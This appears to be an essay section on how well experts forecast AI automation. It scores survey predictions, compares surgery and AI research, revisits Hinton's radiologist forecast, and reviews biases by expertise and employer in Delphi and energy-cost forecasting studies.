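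In September 2026, OpenAI also claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. If mathematicians accept that its model solved the problem without human help, the 2023 respondents' forecast was 24 years too late. Until then, the claim is unconfirmed, but it is a reason to doubt the forecast.

The dispute over machine learning papers is about quality. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that a paper by its AI Scientist-v2 system had passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, one of the conferences in ESPAI's sample. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harder test, in which agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions behind unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents did all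 the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two case studies can't establish what the best systems can do, and the researchers may have judged rival answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the rejections are a good reason not to count the task as done.

Without the disputed tasks, only Python and the Putnam competition remain in the first group. Both have positive errors, while the errors in the second group go in both directions. We would expect this pattern if AI researchers gave dates that were too late for their own kind of work, but that conclusion has at least two problems.

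The largest errors so far concern mathematics, which most of the respondents don't do for a living. If the theorem claims hold up, the researchers will have been more wrong about mathematicians' work than about their own papers. AI's unexpectedly fast progress with text, code and symbols explains both errors without assuming that respondents wanted to protect a profession. It also fits the transcription forecast, which was too late even though the task is far from AI research.

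The other problem is that the forecasts have different time horizons. The Putnam forecast was 35 years, so it would be 26 years too late if AI reached the milestone in nine. The laundry forecast was under six years, so it couldn't be too late by that much. Several companies have shown robots folding laundry since 2023, but a video chosen by the manufacturer doesn't establish that its robot is as fast and careful as a shop employee.

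### Why early results favor people who expected fast progress

The first events anyone can score are those that happen soon after a survey, and people who expected slow progress got these most wrong. Suppose a cautious group forecasts that AI will automate each of three tasks in 20 years, and an optimistic group forecasts 8 years. Automation actually takes 5, 20 and 35 years.

| | Task done in year 5 | Task done in year 20 | Task done in year 35 | Average size of error |
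|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | +15 | 0 | −15 | 10 years |
| Optimistic group | +3 | −12 | −27 | 14 years |

Ten years after the survey, AI has done only the first of the three tasks. The optimists' forecast for it was off by 3 years and the cautious group's by 15, so the optimists appear far more accurate. By year 35, when the errors for all three tasks are known, the cautious group is more accurate overall.

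A fairer method than listing AI's recent achievements is to choose a deadline and include the tasks that AI hasn't done by then. If the cautious group had given each of the three tasks a 30% chance of being done within ten years and the optimists had given each 60%, their Brier scores at the deadline would be 0.22 and 0.29. Lower scores are better, and the cautious group does better here because two of the three tasks remain undone. Levermore's analysis and many forecasting tournaments use this method.

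Deadlines don't completely remove the problem, because questions with deadlines in the same few years all depend on how fast AI happened to improve in those years. A group that always expects rapid progress will do well in a fast period, even if it has no idea when the period will end. This could partly explain the experts' lead over superforecasters in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks.

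More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The superforecasters will score slightly better if he hasn't, but the experts will score better by a much larger margin if he has and the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

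A yearly survey could compare professions' accuracy sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which the AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. If enough surgeons and AI researchers answered a similar survey covering both surgical robots and software, a few rounds would show whether either profession consistently overestimates or underestimates AI progress in its own work.

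### Surgery and AI research in late 2026

Nobody can score the forecasts for the two whole jobs yet, but we can compare how much of each job machines now do.

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report one of the most advanced experiments in autonomous surgery. Without human help, their robot at Johns Hopkins University clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders that had been removed from pigs. The robot had learned from recordings of operations. It completed all 17 steps every time, but took longer than a surgeon would.

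This covers the third of the five steps on the outsider's list for removing a gallbladder. The robot didn't have to free the organ from the liver or work inside a breathing patient. The researchers used dye to imitate blood, which changed how the tissue looked, but the organs couldn't bleed unexpectedly. The robot also never had to decide whether to switch to open surgery. Most of the difficulties on the surgeon's longer list were not tested.

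Eight successes are also too few to establish safety. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in fewer than 1% of these operations. Researchers would need about 300 operations without an injury to show with 95% confidence that a robot's rate is below 1%.

Machines already do part of the daily work in AI research. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it, so the figure is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be. Even half of 26%, however, would be far more than robots' share of surgery.

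Kirgis and colleagues' agents had a strength and weakness similar to the surgical robot's. They could do the well-defined work, which was the engineering, but could not produce a result that experienced researchers would accept. In both jobs, machines have made the most progress on the parts that are easiest to specify.

ESPAI's respondents predicted that surgery would be automated before AI research. Current evidence points the other way, but it doesn't refute the prediction. AI research could be ahead now and still finish last if its remaining parts, such as deciding which questions are worth studying, prove much harder to automate than what remains of surgery.

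The size of the predicted gap looks more doubtful than the order. The 2016 forecasts put the automation of surgery at 2053 and that of AI research at about 2104, some 51 years later, although machines already do much of the programming in AI research. The surgery date is easier to believe, since automated operations on eight pig gallbladders neither confirm it nor rule it out.

AI researchers' own forecasts have moved in this direction. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for automating surgeons' work than respondents in 2016 had, and earlier dates for automating AI researchers' work. The 2023 respondents still expected surgery to be automated before AI research, but they placed it after AI solves a long-standing mathematical problem. That puts it in 2050 at the earliest, later than their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

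### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known forecast by an AI researcher about a medical profession came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

He made two claims that require different evidence, one about what machines would be able to do and another about whether hospitals would need more radiologists.

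Hinton's claim about employment was wrong. Lohr (2025) reports in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. If medical schools and hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, there would have been a shortage of radiologists.

But a growing number of radiologists doesn't show that machines are worse at reading scans. If radiologists spend half their time reading scans and the other half talking to colleagues, planning examinations and performing procedures, an AI that halves the reading time would cut the time per case by a quarter. Each radiologist could then handle a third more cases. If faster and cheaper scans led doctors to order 50% more of them, hospitals would need about 12% more radiologists, even with AI doing half of the reading.

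The claim about capability is harder to score because Hinton didn't define "better than radiologists". By 2021 some systems matched specialists at finding particular conditions in particular kinds of image, but no system could read every type of scan, let alone do the rest of a radiologist's job. His five-year forecast was partly right if he meant narrow tasks, but too early if he meant the whole job. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

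On the broader reading, Hinton made the mistake we would expect from an outsider who knows the technology but little about the task. He treated reading images as the whole job. AI researchers who forecast when surgery will be automated could be making the same mistake by thinking mainly of cutting and sewing. But one famous forecast can't show that they usually do, since people remember and repeat a prediction like Hinton's because it failed so visibly.

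A radiologist who told Hinton in 2016 that hospitals would still be hiring radiologists in 2025 was right, but possibly for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Similarly, continued hiring of surgeons wouldn't show whether ESPAI's forecast was wrong, because that forecast concerns feasibility, not employment. To score it, researchers would have to compare a machine's complication rates and costs with those of surgeons on similar patients.

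## How expertise and employer affect forecasts of other technologies

In his forecast about radiologists, Hinton predicted the success of a technology he had helped to develop. Some surveys about other technologies, going back to the 1990s, recorded each respondent's expertise and employer. These surveys can show whether people who work on a technology generally expect more of it than others do.

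### Optimism among the most knowledgeable

Governments have often collected technology forecasts through Delphi studies, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The average of the last round's estimates serves as the group's judgement (Rowe and Wright 2001, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*). Because the answers are anonymous, a famous professor has no more influence than anyone else.

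Aichholzer (2002), in *Das ExpertInnen-Delphi*, describes a study that the Austrian Academy of Sciences ran for the government in 1997. Working groups with 128 members in total wrote 271 statements about innovations in which Austria might lead within 15 years. One statement was about sensors that detect allergens in air or water and could warn people with asthma. A panel of 1,638 people then judged the statements in their own field, and 1,127 of them did so again after seeing the average answers. For each statement, respondents rated their knowledge of the subject, how likely the innovation was to become reality in Austria within 15 years, and how desirable it would be.

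In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) analyzed this study and a German one from 1993. He found that respondents who said they knew more about a subject were more optimistic about it. Among those who gave their own knowledge the top rating, people working in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. They were especially optimistic about whether an innovation would become reality, how novel it was, and whether their country could lead in selling it.

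Tichy calls this optimism a bias, and attributes it to the experts' involvement in the work and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to use it. But he found a difference between groups, and couldn't have compared the Austrian forecasts with outcomes, because ten of the 15 years they covered were still ahead when he wrote. The top experts may have been right and the others too cautious. Respondents rated likelihood on a five-point scale, so the gap between groups can't be converted into years and compared with ESPAI's.

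The Austrian data could support a better test, because respondents rated their knowledge separately for each statement. The same engineer might rate herself a top expert on allergen sensors but only moderately informed about hearing aids. If she was more optimistic than other people about sensors but not about hearing aids, a generally optimistic outlook couldn't explain the difference. The same reasoning separates an own-job effect from a group's general optimism.

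Delphi studies are less suitable for comparing professions because participants see the group's average answer and tend to move towards it. Aichholzer notes that studies of the method almost always find growing consensus but haven't settled why. Some people may learn from the group while others merely conform. If surgeons and AI researchers took part in the same Delphi study, the first round, before any feedback, would give the better estimate of how far apart their forecasts were.

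Tichy's result fits the suspicion that AI researchers forecast too early a date for automated surgery, since they work on the technology that would make it possible. But it doesn't explain their late date for automating AI research. They know even more about that subject, so they should have been at least as optimistic about it. Tichy also found that top experts' optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations, so the effect may be weaker for a robot that operates without a surgeon, which would be very pioneering.

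### Wanting a technology to succeed

People tend to judge an event as more likely if they want it to happen, which psychologists call desirability bias. Mayraz's "farmers" and "bakers" showed this bias in the prices they predicted. An engineer who has spent ten years on a sensor presumably wants it to succeed, so the same bias could explain Tichy's result.

The Austrian questionnaire asked about both desirability and likelihood, but a correlation between the two wouldn't prove that wishes affected the forecasts. Someone who knows that a sensor raises many false alarms might consider it both less desirable and less likely to reach the market. Mayraz ruled out this kind of explanation by assigning roles at random, but researchers can't randomly assign people to careers in sensor development.

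Respondents also had a reason to exaggerate on purpose. According to Aichholzer, the invitations stressed that the minister intended to act on the results, and the government later set up funding programmes in several of the fields. A company that called its own technology promising might have helped attract money for it. AI researchers who answer ESPAI have much less to gain, because no ministry has promised to act on the survey's aggregate forecast.

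Sabbe and Parotte (2026) found a similar motive when they interviewed experts about small modular nuclear reactors. The experts valued the promises made about these reactors as a chance to rebrand nuclear power and attract resources to it. They saw small reactors as less efficient than large ones but easier to market, and as a step towards reviving large ones. Their public enthusiasm for small reactors was therefore partly strategic, so it would be a poor guide to what they expected of the technology.

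Experts can also be too optimistic without wanting a particular outcome, because a field can attract people who are already optimistic about it, as AGI research may. *The Quality of Expertise*, a theoretical paper in the journal Management Science, argues that this should happen in every field, because people research a question only if they think the research will be fruitful.

### Nuclear and solar power

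Energy researchers have measured more precisely how forecasts differ by employer. They use structured interviews or questionnaires, called expert elicitations, in which specialists give a range of values for a quantity such as a technology's cost in 2030. The specialists usually work in industry, universities or government. These studies are the closest parallel to a survey of surgeons and AI researchers, because people with different employers forecast the same quantity.

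Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations*, combined three surveys of European and American experts. After controlling for characteristics of the experts, the reactors and the surveys, they found that government experts expected costs 14% higher than academics did, and industry experts 32% higher. If academics expected a reactor to cost $5,000 per kilowatt of capacity, government experts would expect $5,700 and industry experts $6,600.

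The gap between the industry experts' and academics' cost estimates is large compared with the expected effect of public spending. On average, the experts expected each doubling of public spending on research and demonstration to cut costs by 8%. At that rate, spending would have to increase about tenfold to lower the industry experts' estimate to the academics'. The gap is also large compared with the experts' own uncertainty. The range between an expert's 10th and 90th percentiles averaged 58% of the median estimate, and the gap is more than half that wide.

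People in business were the most optimistic group in the Delphi studies, but here they were the most pessimistic. Industry experts may be more pessimistic because they know more about what goes wrong when a company builds a reactor. Self-interest could bias their forecasts either way. A company selling reactors would like buyers to expect low costs, while one asking for subsidies might prefer the government to expect high ones. The controls can't separate the effects of knowledge and self-interest, because both depend on the employer.

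*The Effects of Expert Selection, Elicitation Design, and R&D Assumptions* (Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues, 2015) found that neither employer nor nationality affected experts' central estimates of solar power costs. The paper put the answers of 65 experts from five European and American studies into a common form.

| | Nuclear power | Solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Industry compared with academics | 32% higher cost | No effect found |
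| Government compared with academics | 14% higher cost | No effect found |
| US experts compared with European experts | 22% lower cost | No effect found |
| Who was less confident | US experts | European experts, in some versions of the analysis |

The solar comparison covered 65 people in three kinds of job, so it could have missed a real difference. If the groups were equal in size and each person gave one estimate, comparing two groups would often miss a gap smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. Still, an effect like the one for nuclear power might well have shown up to some degree.

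Solar panels are standard products with published prices, so an academic can learn their cost about as easily as a manufacturer can. Reactors are large construction projects, and much of what drives up their cost may be known only to the companies involved. If this explains the different results, occupation should matter most where one group has experience that others can't look up. Surgery would then resemble nuclear power more than solar power. The two studies don't test this explanation, and two technologies are too few to establish it.

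Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, extended the comparison to 16 elicitations with 169 experts, adding biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. The effects of employer and country again varied by technology. In general, private-sector experts were more confident than academics and government experts, giving narrower ranges.

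That result is relevant to the claim from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. It supports the claim if academic researchers count as the closest, but contradicts it if the companies that build and sell the technology do. Forecasts about surgery have the same ambiguity, because AI researchers know more about AI while surgeons know more about the work.

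The survey method also affected forecasts. *The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions*, an earlier draft of the solar analysis by Diaz Anadon, Liu and colleagues, found that experts interviewed in person gave more optimistic cost forecasts for 2030. If a study interviewed surgeons face to face but sent AI researchers an online form, this effect could look like a difference between professions.

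### How the forecasts turned out

Differences between groups' forecasts don't show which group was right, so the more useful studies compare old forecasts with what happened. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, write that many expert forecasts reviewed this way were inaccurate and often seriously overconfident. Experts are overconfident if, for example, they give ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time, but 25 of 50 outcomes fall outside those ranges instead of about 10.

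Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts from experts and statistical models with actual energy costs in 2019. The models' ranges captured the actual costs more often, and their median forecasts were closer. But all the methods, including expert elicitation, underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

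Many models of this kind use an experience curve, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

C(x) = C₀ (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total amount produced so far, and C₀ is the cost when production had reached x₀. The experience rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which the cost falls each time total production doubles. With an experience rate of 20%, a tenfold increase in total production cuts the cost by a little more than half. The model contains no information about engineering problems, so the hopes and worries of the people working on them don't affect its forecasts. But it needs a long record of costs, which a new technology doesn't have.

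The errors that Meng and colleagues found affect how Tichy's result should be interpreted. Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with less specialized people, because the specialists are the most optimistic. Adding cautious people improves a forecast that is too optimistic but worsens one that already underestimates progress. The domain experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon removal but too pessimistic about AI, so the direction of the error can't be assumed.

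Models also do well against experts in other fields. De Palma's (2006) blog post *Overconfidence Biases* mentions that *Expert Political Judgment*, a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, discusses how statistical models tend to outperform human judgement. De Palma's own example is a panel of government and outside experts that the CIA convened in 1997. The panel concluded that North Korea's government was likely to collapse within five years, but it was still in power nine years later. One failure is weak evidence of how often experts fail, but it shows that a panel of specialists with access to official information can be badly wrong.

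Expertise helps with some predictions. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of a behavioral experiment on education policy. The economists predicted both the average outcomes and the effects of the treatments far more accurately. But they could draw on their knowledge of similar experiments, whereas no surgeon or AI researcher has seen a profession like surgery become automated.

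Health technology is closer to the case of surgery. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of methods for forecasting new health technologies, reports research suggesting that forecasts are more accurate when the experts know more and when they answer in several rounds. It also cites Tichy's finding that the most knowledgeable experts are more optimistic. Experts can be both more accurate and more optimistic, just as Li's peer reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Eight of the studies in the review relied only on experts, which other forecasting specialists advise against.

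Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues compared a technology forecasting exercise with what had happened five years later, and found that the experts had wrongly expected some technologies to succeed and wrongly dismissed others. They suggest that experts find it hard to keep thinking about what a technology does for the user separately from its current form. A surgeon might similarly dismiss a surgical robot because it lacks a sense of touch, when what matters is whether it can avoid tearing the tissue.

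*Overconfident Pessimism*, a forum post, describes how experts can be too sure that a technology is far away. Some scientists say that nobody can predict when a particular technology will arrive, but also that it certainly won't be soon. The post argues that these claims contradict each other, because ruling out the near future requires knowing how fast the technology will develop. This objection applies to a surgeon who considers AI unpredictable but is certain that no robot will operate alone before 2050. It applies less well to someone who can name a step that will take a known amount of time, such as a ten-year trial.

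### Combining what different experts know

Savage and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of knowledge. In their method, specialists in a technology exchange judgements over several rounds with people who understand public policy and how new technologies spread. They ran a pilot study to test whether thinking systematically about influences outside the technology would change people's forecasts. Forecasters who were briefed on these influences gave wider ranges than those who weren't.

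Outcomes often fall outside experts' ranges, so widening the ranges is a change in the right direction. But a wider range is an improvement only if it contains more of the outcomes and is still precise enough to use. The pilot tested the briefing, not the whole exchange between the two kinds of expert, so it doesn't establish that the full method makes forecasts more accurate.

For ESPAI's question, the briefing would also need surgeons in place of the policy specialists, because policy and customer demand affect adoption, which the survey excludes.

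Another approach is to ask experts about what they know and use a model to make the forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rated how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to be customized, which they can judge reliably. The researchers then used the experience rates of existing technologies with similar ratings to project the cost. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs, though wider ranges would make such overlap easier to achieve.

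Surgeons could likewise rate the steps of an operation by how much they vary between patients and how quickly a mistake becomes dangerous. To turn those ratings into forecasts, researchers would need a record of how long machines took to master other tasks with similar ratings. METR's measurements provide part of this record for software, but nothing comparable exists for surgery.

### What carries over to AI

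People with different employers can make substantially different forecasts of the same thing, but the size of the gap depends on the technology. A large gap between surgeons and AI researchers in a survey would therefore be weak evidence about lawyers or truck drivers.

Involvement can also shift forecasts, but not in a consistent direction, so we can't use the direction found in one of these studies to correct ESPAI's date for surgery.

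None of the studies asked people to forecast a technology that would replace them. A nuclear engineer who expects cheap reactors is predicting more work for the profession, whereas a surgeon who expects cheap robotic surgeons is predicting less. The comparisons can therefore help show whether people who develop a technology are optimistic about it, which could affect when AI researchers expect other people's jobs to be automated. They can't show whether people forecast a later date for their own replacement.

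The energy researchers also had an easier quantity to forecast. The cost of a solar panel changes every year, so an error in a 2030 forecast starts to show long before 2030. Experts can disagree about the future cost and still agree on what they are forecasting. There is no such number for "outperform a surgeon", so respondents need a definition to be sure they are forecasting the same event.

Researchers could make the surgical question more like the energy one by asking for quantities. Surgeons and AI researchers could each forecast how the best autonomous system will perform in 2030 and 2035, giving its rate of bile duct injuries, its cost per operation, and the share of patients for whom a human has to take over. Hospitals already record the first two for human surgeons, which would provide a benchmark. Analysts could score the forecasts without waiting for everyone to agree that a machine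 can do the whole job.
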